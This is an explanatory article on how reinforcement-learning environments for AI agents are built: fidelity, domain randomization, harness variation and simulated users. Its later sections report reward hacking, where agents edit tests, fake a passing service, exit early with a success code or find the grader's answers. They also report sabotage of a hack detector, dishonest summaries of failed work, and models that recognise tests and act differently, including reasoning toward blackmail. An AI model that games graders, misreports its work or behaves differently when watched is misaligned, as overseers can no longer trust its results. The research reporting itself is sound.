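Labs could help by publishing a dated list of the types of environment they used, with the number of tasks in each. They may refuse because the list is commercially valuable, but an independent auditor could examine it in confidence. The auditor could apply the Foundation's test for similar games, checking whether one short program solves both a training game and a private test game.

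An experiment could separate pretraining from environments. A lab would take an older and a newer pretrained model and train each with an older and a newer collection of environments, keeping the RL algorithm, the amount of RL compute and the harness the same. Suppose the four resulting agents scored as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Older environments | Newer environments |
|---|---|---|
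| Older pretrained model | 5% | 15% |
| Newer pretrained model | 20% | 70% |

The newer environments would add 10 points to the older model's score and 50 to the newer model's. No single percentage would then describe the environments' contribution, because most of their benefit would depend on better pretraining. A fifth run could use the newer model and the newer environments, with every puzzle game replaced by an equal amount of other practice. If the ARC-AGI-3 score stayed near 70%, the ability would have come from something other than the puzzle games. If the score fell sharply, practice on similar games would be the likely explanation.

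Five training runs at frontier scale would be expensive, but labs could run the experiment with smaller models. Frieder's system shows that open models are now good enough for the results to be informative. One of its competition entries used weights trained with RL, though Frieder credits the system's performance to many complementary choices.

Test makers can look for evidence that models have trained on similar tasks, even without the labs' help. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, according to Faisal, and models finished before then can't have trained on copies of it. The Foundation could also write a second set of tasks in a format it never publishes and test every new model on both sets. If later models improved much faster on the published format than on the secret one, the most likely reason would be training on tasks like the published ones.

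## How closely must training match real use?

A strong agent can lose much of its score when only the software around it changes, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. A lab that builds or buys environments therefore has to decide which features of the real setting to reproduce, and how exactly. The decision also affects how many environments the lab can afford. Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a copy of a website and about $300,000, or 15 times as much, for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack.

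### Close copies or varied practice

*Fidelity* is how closely a training environment reproduces the setting in which the agent will work. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) of Surge AI, which sells such environments, argue for high fidelity. They suspect that agents trained on contrived tasks in simplified simulations learn tricks that work only there. On this view, an agent meant for customer support should practise with a support team's tools, policies and records. The records should be as messy as real ones, with conflicting timestamps and missing entries.

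Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed agreed. A researcher at a lab complained that people use AI to make buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. A founder said coding environments were starting to include the tools engineers use every day, such as GitHub and a task tracker, rather than just a repository and its tests.

Others think training needn't look real if it varies enough and makes the right demands. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) wrote that with enough variation in a robotics simulator, the real world "may appear to the model as just another variation". Liu and colleagues think the best training environments for language-model agents give the agent a lot of information to sift and force it to plan far ahead, whether or not the environments resemble real work.

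The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Mehta and colleagues say that every record and tool in their simulated company is there to support varied, difficult tasks, and they see no value in making the simulation bigger for its own sake. The camps disagree about whether resemblance to real work itself makes skills carry over.

### Robots that trained on unrealistic pictures

Tobin and colleagues used *domain randomization*, which means randomly changing features of a simulator between training examples. They trained neural networks to locate a geometric object on a table from a single camera image. In the simulated images, every surface had a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, and the lights, the camera angle and the number of other objects also changed. On 480 real images, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using two of these networks picked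 up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

Some kinds of variation helped much more than others. When Tobin and colleagues left objects other than the target out of the training images, the average error in real scenes containing such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. They kept the size and shape of the simulated objects accurate and the camera close to its real position. Colour could vary freely because it gave no clue to where an object was.

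That work used labelled images and no RL. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, extended the method to RL at OpenAI. Existing software worked out which moves would solve the cube, and a neural network trained entirely in simulation had to make a robot hand carry them out. For each attempt, the simulator drew friction, gravity, time delays and many other features at random, each from its own range:

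$$\lambda_i \sim U(\phi_i^L, \phi_i^H).$$

Training began with both limits of each range set to the real robot's value, so nothing varied. The system then repeatedly set one feature to one of its limits and tested the network there. If the network averaged at least 20 successes, the system moved that limit outward, and if it averaged 10 or fewer, the system moved it inward. So the simulated worlds became more varied only as fast as the network learned to cope with them.

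To compare this with ranges chosen by hand, Akkaya and colleagues used a simpler task. The hand had to turn a block to one target position after another, up to 50 times, without dropping it. These are the average numbers of successes in 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones:

| How the ranges were chosen | Training time | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
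| Automatically | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatically, later in the same run | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, in a longer and larger run | longer | 46.7 | 32.0 |

After equal training time, the two methods did about equally well in simulation, but the network with automatic ranges did five times as well on the real robot. Ten trials is a small sample, but even the best trial with hand-chosen ranges had only 11 successes, fewer than the average with automatic ranges.

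Training matched carefully to one robot also worked much less well after the robot changed. OpenAI had earlier spent months tuning its simulation by hand, and the resulting network averaged 18.8 successes. When Akkaya and colleagues retested the network after OpenAI had modified the robot, it averaged 4.0. Office software changes too, so an agent that has learned one version of a program in detail could have the same problem.

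Accuracy still mattered. Akkaya and colleagues improved their simulation by modelling some of the hand's tendons and adjusting the simulated joints to match recordings of the real hand. On a simplified cube, the average number of successful face turns rose from 4.8 to 14.3. They calibrated the cube only roughly and relied on random variation to compensate for the errors. It therefore seems best to copy whatever determines the right action as accurately as possible and to vary everything else.

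Unrealistic data can also supplement real data. *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, an NVIDIA paper on recognizing objects, reports that training on unrealistic random images and then fine-tuning on real ones gave better results than training on real images alone.

The lesson for office agents is limited. A robot hand has the same task in simulation and in reality, turning a cube, and the difficulty comes from physical details that nobody can measure exactly. An office agent may also face a task it has never practised, and varying the details of familiar tasks doesn't necessarily prepare it for that.

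### A simulated computer shop

Corecraft, Surge AI's main example of a high-fidelity environment, simulates customer support at an online shop for computer parts. The agent has 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records. To answer one customer, it may have to check an order, find out whether two components fit together, read the warranty and look for current promotions. Experts wrote the tasks and a list of requirements for each, and a language model checks the agent's answer against that list.

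In one task, the agent has to find every order for a product in November, but the search tool returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got ten orders, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. A simplified shop without this realistic limit would not have revealed the mistake, and training there would not have taught an agent to avoid it.

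Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 Corecraft tasks. It went through the tasks once, with 16 attempts at each, and earned a reward equal to the share of requirements it met. On 150 held-out tasks, where a pass meant meeting every requirement, its pass rate rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also improved on tests from outside Corecraft:

| Test | Before | After |
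|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail (conversations with a shop's customers) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel (several function calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |

The gain on τ²-Bench Retail is the least surprising, since the setting is another shop. Toolathlon includes work as different as managing servers and grading coursework, and the model solved 19 of its 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10. This is good evidence that practice in one detailed workplace can help a large model in others.

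The experiment isn't evidence that realism caused the gains, because Mehta and colleagues didn't also train GLM 4.6 in a simpler version of the same shop. The model might have gained as much from 1,000 well-graded tool-use tasks in a tidy, artificial world. Mehta and colleagues leave that comparison to future work and suggest running it with machine-made tasks, simpler grading or less complex records. *Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026), a workshop abstract on the same experiment, attributes the gains partly to realistic workflows, but the full paper says only that such features are consistent with the gains.

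DeepSeek's model also improved on τ²-Bench after RL in invented environments, which suggests that gains of this kind don't require close copies. But the two companies used different models and different amounts of training, so we can't tell from their results whether Corecraft's realism made its gains any larger.

### A box puzzle and a science laboratory

Liu and colleagues come closer to a fair test of realism because they trained the same model in four environments that differ in how realistic they are. ALFWorld, the simulated household, is similar to SciWorld, a laboratory with more equipment and longer tasks. The other two are WebShop and Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle.

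These are the success rates (%) of the model they had fine-tuned on recorded attempts before RL, with the results from the training environment in bold:

| RL training in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
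| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Every score outside the training environment fell. Resemblance did not decide how well skills carried over. ALFWorld is the training environment most like SciWorld, since in both the agent moves between rooms and handles objects, but training in ALFWorld cut the SciWorld success rate from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training in Sokoban cut it to 13.0%. Liu and colleagues describe this as stronger generalization from Sokoban, but it would be more accurate to say that training in Sokoban lowered the success rate less.

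Even this advantage disappeared with more training. ALFWorld training had raised the model's ALFWorld score by 61 points, while Sokoban training had raised its Sokoban score by 36, so ALFWorld training may have changed the model more. When Liu and colleagues trained in Sokoban for twice as long, the Sokoban gain passed 65 points and the SciWorld success rate fell to 9.7%, slightly lower than after ALFWorld training. In WebShop, the longer Sokoban run still did much less harm, with a success rate of 36.9% compared with 30.5% after ALFWorld training. The results therefore count against the idea that a realistic setting is enough, but they don't show that puzzles are better.

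Liu and colleagues attribute the ranking to how much information an environment presents and how much planning it requires. They measured information by the average length of the text describing each situation, which was about 1,600 characters in ALFWorld and around 3,000 in the others. They measured planning by the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban, which did the least harm, had fairly high values on both measures.

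With only four environments, many other differences could produce the same ranking. ALFWorld and SciWorld also score almost the same on the planning measure, at 42.0 and 43.5 steps. Because failures count as 50 steps, the measure partly reflects how often the model fails. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

### Adding distractions

They then tested the information part of their explanation with an experiment. In half the training attempts, they added irrelevant text that the agent had to learn to ignore, leaving the task, the actions and the reward unchanged. For a household task, the added text might mention that the wall is blue, or describe a monitor showing a random shopping page.

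Liu and colleagues tested this in three training environments, using both the fine-tuned model and a version that had skipped the fine-tuning. Of the 15 success rates outside the training environment, 11 were higher than after ordinary training, 3 were lower and 1 was the same. The average difference was about 3 percentage points. For example, the fine-tuned model's success rate in ALFWorld was 25.8% after WebShop training with distractions and 17.0% after WebShop training without them. One of the decreases was in Sokoban, where the version without fine-tuning scored 11.2% after ALFWorld training with distractions and 14.0% after ALFWorld training without them.

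This is better evidence than the ranking of four environments, because only the added text changed. A household where a monitor shows random shopping pages is, if anything, less realistic than one without, yet practice there usually did less harm to other skills. But the distractions mostly limited losses rather than producing gains, and only 1 of the 15 success rates ended up above its level before RL. A lab that tries this should take the added text from outside its test environments, because reading test material might by itself raise the model's score.

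Xi and colleagues found small average gains where Liu and colleagues found losses, probably because the two studies used different tests and their models had different starting points. Most of Xi's gains came from BabyAI, which Liu and colleagues didn't use. Liu's model also started with newly learned skills that it could lose, while Xi's models started with simple bad habits that training could correct.

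That can't be the whole explanation, because Liu's version without fine-tuning had never trained in ALFWorld, and its success rate there fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after WebShop training. Liu and colleagues used a Llama model and Xi and colleagues used Qwen models, so the model family may matter too, but nobody has run both models through the same experiment.

### Appearance and rules

Realism covers many separate features of an environment, and a lab can copy some without the others. Appearance is the easiest to judge and probably the least valuable to copy exactly. An agent that works by calling tools never sees what the application looks like.

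Appearance matters more to an agent that works from screenshots, but the robotics results suggest that such an agent needs varied appearances more than one perfect copy. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to judge the position of the Rubik's cube from camera images. When it trained on simulated images with a fixed appearance, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. When the appearance varied, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in reality. By the same reasoning, a lab might do better to vary the layout, colours and fonts of a copied website than to match the original pixel for pixel. However, web pages differ from camera images, and none of these studies tested this approach on them.

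An environment's rules determine what each action does, so there is more reason to copy them closely. If a button in a copied application only saves a form but the real one also emails the customer, an agent can learn a harmful habit from the copy. The improved simulation of OpenAI's robot hand shows how much accurate rules can help when a machine has to act. The evidence for language-model agents is indirect. GPT-5.2's incomplete list of orders shows that small details, such as a limit on search results, can determine whether an agent succeeds, but it doesn't show how much training with that detail would help.

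Mehta and colleagues give another case where the answer depends on how the business works. A customer asks what a custom computer would cost, and Claude Opus 4.6 adds up the prices of the parts. It doesn't check, as a human agent routinely would, whether the shop sells the same computer ready-built for less. A copy of the shop without ready-built computers would look just as convincing, but would mark Claude's answer as correct.

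### Tools and the harness

The best evidence on any single kind of resemblance concerns the harness, the program that connects the model to its tasks and their environments. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) changed only the harness and kept the tasks and environments the same. They split the harness into five parts and made three versions of each: the standing instructions, the tools, the form of the tools' output, the handling of long records and the working procedure. For example, one version of the tools has a plain name for the command that runs code, while another has a meaningless name for it and includes fake tools that do nothing.

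Five parts with three versions each give $3^5 = 243$ possible harnesses. Bai and colleagues trained on 18 of them, chosen so that every pair of versions from different parts appears equally often. Any two parts have $3 \times 3 = 9$ pairs of versions, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of 9. A standard result in experimental design also requires at least $1 + 5 \times (3-1) = 11$ harnesses, so 18 is the smallest number that works.

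They compared this with training in one basic harness, for the same number of steps. These are the scores of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on held-out tasks such as organizing and editing files. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, whose harness was not part of the training:

| Training | Basic harness | 18 unseen harnesses | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| In the basic harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
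| In 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The model trained in one harness lost almost 12 points when the harness changed, while the model trained in 18 lost only 1 point and did as well as the first in the basic harness. The 18 unseen harnesses only recombine parts of the training harnesses, so Claude Code is a harder test, and the advantage of training in 18 shrank to 3.6 points there. On PinchBench, a separate set of office and coding tasks, training in one harness brought no gain in Claude Code, while training in 18 raised the score from 51.5 to 59.8.

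To compare artificial variety with a single realistic harness, Bai and colleagues also trained a copy of the model in OpenClaw, a complex harness that people use for real work, and tested it in Claude Code. It averaged 36.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 41.2 for the model trained in the 18 artificial harnesses. The artificial harnesses also worked better for a 4-billion-parameter model. When a lab doesn't know which harness its customers will use, training in varied harnesses therefore seems better than training in a single realistic one. If the lab does know, training in that exact harness may work just as well, as it did with the basic harness.

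Most of the benefit came from a little variety. On the file tasks, the smaller model scored 37.3 in unseen harnesses after training in one harness, about 48.8 after three and 52.8 after 18. Training in all 243 worked less well than training in 18, even though the 243 included the harnesses used for testing. Bai and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, so with 243 harnesses the model had little practice in each.

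These results make it more plausible that varied training could narrow the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. The models Bai and colleagues trained are far less capable, but they had a similar weakness, and they improved most at following the required procedure, recovering from errors and keeping track of progress.

### Vague requests

People rarely give a colleague the exact identifier of a file or calendar. Turing, a company that sells training data and environments, measured how much the identifier helps agents in Calendar Gym, an imitation of Google Calendar with several users and more than 25 tools. In one scenario, the agent must give Alice access to Bob's project calendar, and the grader then checks the calendar database. According to Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), agents succeeded 89% of the time when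 the request contained the calendar's identifier and 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary words.

Both versions required the same change to the database, but with the vaguer request the agent first had to find out which calendar Bob meant. Some agents picked the first calendar that looked right without checking it. Others looked up the same thing repeatedly or invented an identifier. In a sample of 500 failed tool calls from the same environment, 51% used the right tool with the wrong details, while 23% used the wrong tool.

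The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) rounds these results to 90% and 40% and applies them to Calendar Gym's tasks in general. Turing itself reported them for a single scenario, without naming the models or giving the number of attempts. The gap may therefore be quite different for other tasks or for current models.

Still, the result is a good reason to include ordinary wording in training, because without it the agent never has to practise the step that caused the failures. Adding it also takes little work, since a lab can rewrite its requests without rebuilding the software. Turing tested agents but didn't train them, so we don't know how much of the gap such practice would close.

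Bob's request was vague, but the agent could find the one right answer by looking, which isn't possible for many real requests. *ToolGym* (2026), which presents another environment for tool-using agents, observes that requirements in real work are often underspecified or fuzzy. If Bob has two project calendars, a good assistant asks which one to share. An agent can practise asking only if the environment contains someone who can answer and the grader doesn't penalize it for failing to guess what the user wanted.

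### Simulated users

A second language model usually plays the user. The trainer gives this model a goal and some facts that the agent needs, and the model answers the agent's questions. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* documentation describes software that runs such conversations and then checks the agent's replies and its changes to the records. Barber and Denain's interviewees reported growing interest in training with users who respond over many turns, whereas benchmarks mostly give the agent one request and grade the result.

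There is little evidence that simulated users improve training. GLM 4.6 improved at τ²-Bench's customer conversations after training in Corecraft, where each attempt ended with the agent's final response to a request. Serving a customer apparently depends largely on finding the right records and applying the right policy, which an agent can practise without a long conversation. But nobody trained the same model with a simulated customer, so the gain might have been larger with one.

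Simulated users can also be unrealistic. A language model playing a customer, given the full brief, may answer every question clearly and patiently, while a real customer may be annoyed, misremember an order number or change the request halfway through. An agent trained only with the simulated customer could learn to ask far too many questions. An obvious remedy would be to vary the simulated user's knowledge, patience and manner, much as a lab might vary the harness. The lab would then need to test the agent with real people, because a test with the same simulated users would share their faults.

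### Task length

One founder told Barber and Denain that training is moving toward long tasks, in which an agent works through several programs before submitting a result. But Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Agents can do much longer jobs now, so training tasks that matched typical use in 2025 would be too short for what companies want today.

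Skills can carry over from short tasks to longer ones, as they did for the two larger models in *CrossEnv*. In *Agent World Model*, however, the gains were mostly on the tasks with the fewest tool calls. The longest tasks also tend to be hard in other ways, so this pattern doesn't isolate the effect of length.

A longer task often still yields only one score, so it isn't necessarily better practice. But some problems arise only in long tasks. On a job that lasts for days, an agent has to decide which findings to write down before the record of its work gets too long for its memory, and a short task may never require that decision.

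## What agents learn when the grader is wrong

A model learns from the grader's score, so a training environment can reproduce a workplace's tools, records and vague requests exactly and still teach the wrong behaviour. If the grader is flawed, the model may find a way to get full marks without doing the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

### A repair that fixes nothing

In the web-service example, suppose the final test requests the home page and passes if any page comes back. The proper repair is to correct the port number in the configuration file and restart the service. But an agent could instead use a single command to start Python's built-in web server, which would answer the request with a list of the files in the current folder. The test would pass even though the customer's service was still broken. A more exact copy of the customer's machine wouldn't help, because the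 fault is in the test.

Suppose two of the model's eight attempts pass, one by repairing the service and the other by starting the substitute server. GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.73, so it reinforces the shortcut as strongly as the repair. If the model identifies the incorrect port number in another attempt but mistypes the correction, that attempt gets −0.58. As training continues, the model uses the shortcut more often because it passes every time, while attempts at the repair often fail.

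A simplified model of training shows how quickly the shortcut can take over. Suppose that in each new round, the model uses each method as often as it appeared among the last round's successful attempts. If a share $s$ of attempts use the shortcut, which always passes, and real repairs pass with probability $h$, then the share $s'$ in the next round satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{1}{h} \times \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

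The odds of using the shortcut grow by a factor of $1/h$ each round. If 1% of attempts use it at first, the results are:

| Pass rate of real repairs | Attempts using the shortcut after one round | Rounds until most attempts use it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 7 |
| 25% | 4% | 4 |
| 2% | 34% | 2 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 |

GRPO changes a model much more gently than this, and the model would also get better at real repairs, which would slow the shortcut's spread. Still, hard tasks are the most vulnerable, and a rare cheat on one influences training as much as a rare success. On an impossible task, training can reinforce only cheating. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring such pressures in real training runs.

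The forum essay *We need to RL less* blames reward hacking on too much training at the limit of a model's ability. It suggests using tasks that the model passes within about four tries on average. Such tasks are also more informative by Ord's measure, since a task with a 25% pass rate provides 0.81 bits per attempt and one with a 2% pass rate provides 0.14. But Zhang, Neubig and Yue's small models gained new abilities from problems they had solved only occasionally, so a lab that dropped its hardest tasks might lose some of the gains it wanted from RL.

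### What builders and evaluators have seen

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One said "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". Interviewees described agents that searched for a published solution or opened later versions of a code repository that already contained the fix. A founder said securing a grader takes many rounds of checking.

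Some of these interviewees sell environments and benefit when buyers worry about quality, but independent evaluators have seen the same behaviour. NIST, the US standards agency, cites METR's reports of models that modified the tests or scoring code, or obtained the answer the grader used to check their work. It also cites Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers online.

*Reward Hacking*, an online note, describes two subtler cheats from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In a task to speed up some training code, the model moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on that data. The grader correctly measured speed in the first task and accuracy in the second, but neither score reflected what the designers wanted.

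Graders also make the opposite mistake and reject correct solutions. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution. Training on such a test penalizes good work. If the test rejects every honest solution, the task belongs in the last row of the table, where only cheating can earn a reward.

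### Code that passes and code that people accept

Even when an agent doesn't cheat, a grader can be wrong because it checks only part of what the job requires. METR has measured this twice by comparing test results with human review.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its code changes, including four that had passed, and found none that could have been merged into the projects' code without further work. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing change, about a third of the time the original developers spent on an issue. The estimate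 is rough, and these two projects have unusually high standards.

One of the agent's functions contains a useless check that tests would miss. The function is meant to cut text at given positions without splitting an emoji. It sets a count to one more than the number of breaks it finds, then checks whether the count is zero, which can never happen. The check doesn't affect the function's output, so no test of that output will fail because of it. Training a model on such tests doesn't discourage useless checks, although they make code harder to maintain.

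The second comparison used the projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified issues. The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

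Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that approval on 34% of issues would count as 50%. The models' average score was 24 points lower under human review than under the automated tests with this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

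Some rejections were about style, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the original problem. Wrongly failed work was much rarer. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. They had one try and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a change after review. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems. Much of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so the shortfall can shrink quickly, and the study doesn't cover the models of late 2026. But a lab that used these tests as its grader would have given full reward to many changes that the maintainers would have sent back.

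### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether a habit of cheating on coding tests spreads beyond them. They took a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. One trick ends the test program early with the exit code that signals success, so the grader records a pass. They then ran RL on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing ones they knew a model could exploit.

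The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, it also got sharply worse on tests for other kinds of misconduct, though the training had not rewarded any of it. It cooperated with fictional attackers and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

They tried several remedies. Safety training on ordinary chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. They also changed the instructions during RL to describe cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

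That result supports the researchers' explanation of why the misconduct spread. In the text used for pretraining, people who cheat often do other bad things too, so reinforcing forbidden cheating may also reinforce other bad behavior. Permitted cheating doesn't have the same associations. But changing the instructions doesn't fix the grader, and a model trained this way still hasn't learned to do the tasks. The researchers also made cheating unusually easy to learn by describing the tricks and selecting exploitable environments. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of what can happen once a model learns to cheat, but weaker evidence of how often ordinary training teaches a model to cheat.

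*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, found that some models are slow to learn to exploit flawed graders. The group built about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of flawed grader, plus a secure grader for comparison. The easiest grader to exploit passes any code containing a particular comment. With a harder one, the submitted code can alter the inputs the grader uses to compute the correct answers. The problem descriptions contained hints about the flaws.

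EleutherAI's researchers tried many versions of RL on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. The researchers then switched to supervised fine-tuning, using examples of 13 kinds of cheat, and tested the models on 13 other kinds. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35% of the flaws in these tests when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25%, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%.

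The two studies don't contradict each other, because EleutherAI measured whether one kind of test cheating leads to another and didn't look for sabotage or deception. Together they suggest the harm from a flawed grader depends heavily on the model, so a lab can't assume that an environment safe for one model will be safe for the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still lists whether RL with flawed environments causes wider misconduct as a research question in *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*.

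Environments may also teach agents to persist when they should stop. The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* points out that when an environment has no simulated user, an agent can earn a reward only by sticking with the task. A model trained in many such environments could learn never to stop, and search for ever smaller flaws in the grader when it can't find an honest solution. On this argument, agents need practice on tasks where the best response is to report that the task can't be done. The grader would have to reward that report, but only when it is true.

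### Models that recognize a test

Labs hope that an agent that behaves well in training and testing will also behave well in real use. They have less reason to expect this if the agent can tell real use from training and testing and acts differently in it.

Models now often recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Models also recognize tests during training. According to a summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a new model) by the company blog Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes in coding environments prone to exploitation showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% were actively exploitative.

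*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), discusses the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity in simulated situations, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

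Another pseudonymous writer, peralice (2026), describes a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the prompt was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous model's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

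If the line worked by telling Fable 5.2 that it was being tested, ordinary test results could be badly misleading. Suppose the model recognizes a share $q$ of its tests without being told, cheats in 7% of those and cheats in 34% of the others. Its measured cheating rate is then

$$0.07q + 0.34(1-q),$$

which is about 20% if it recognizes half of them. Users would still meet the 34% rate in similar work. The example is only illustrative, because peralice calls the findings very tentative and chose the prompt change that seemed most telling. The added line may also have worked partly as a warning.

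Models don't always behave better when they recognize a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being evaluated. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. In one case it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's "solution". A model could therefore cheat in tests because it takes them for games, yet behave better with real customers, so test recognition makes bad results harder to interpret as well as good ones.

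Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In its next system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Better graders and closer checks

Builders can close the obvious loopholes by cutting off web access, removing later versions from a code repository, and running the tests in a fresh container that the agent can't touch, as Amazon's system does. In the web-service example, the test could check for text that only the real service produces.

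However, fixing known flaws may leave the worst ones in place. AISI warns that developers correct the hacks they notice, so those that remain are likely to be harder to catch. In the simplified model of training, even a rare hack can take over. If real solutions pass 2% of the time, a shortcut used in only 1 of 10,000 attempts does so by the third round. In practice, an agent would first have to find the shortcut during training, which could take a long time, but a lab makes millions of attempts.

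A second approach is to grade more of what the job requires with a *rubric*, a list of requirements that a language model checks. This could catch many of the faults METR found, since documentation and tests are easy to list as requirements. Combining the two kinds of grading can also help training, as it did for Wang and colleagues' tool-using model. But both AI judges and detailed checklists let through poor work on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. METR considers it an important open question how well such judges can replace tests on messier work.

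Labs can also inspect how the agent got its result. METR did this by hand in its first comparison and excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human developer's solution on GitHub. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Inspectors therefore need to check the commands an agent ran and the files it changed.

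If the lab then penalizes the model for whatever its inspectors catch, it adds another grader for the model to get around. AISI's research agenda cites evidence that some ways of supervising a model's process lead to cheating that is harder to spot. A lab can reduce this risk by using one strict grader only for measurement, as EleutherAI did with its secure grader. A growing gap between that grader's scores and the training grader's is a warning, but it doesn't prove cheating. Part of EleutherAI's gap came from honest coding mistakes that the weaker grader missed.

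### Whether newer models cheat less

Barber and Denain noted that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, though builders still treated it as their top concern. Later reports also suggest a decline. According to Digital Applied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of failed coding sessions 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

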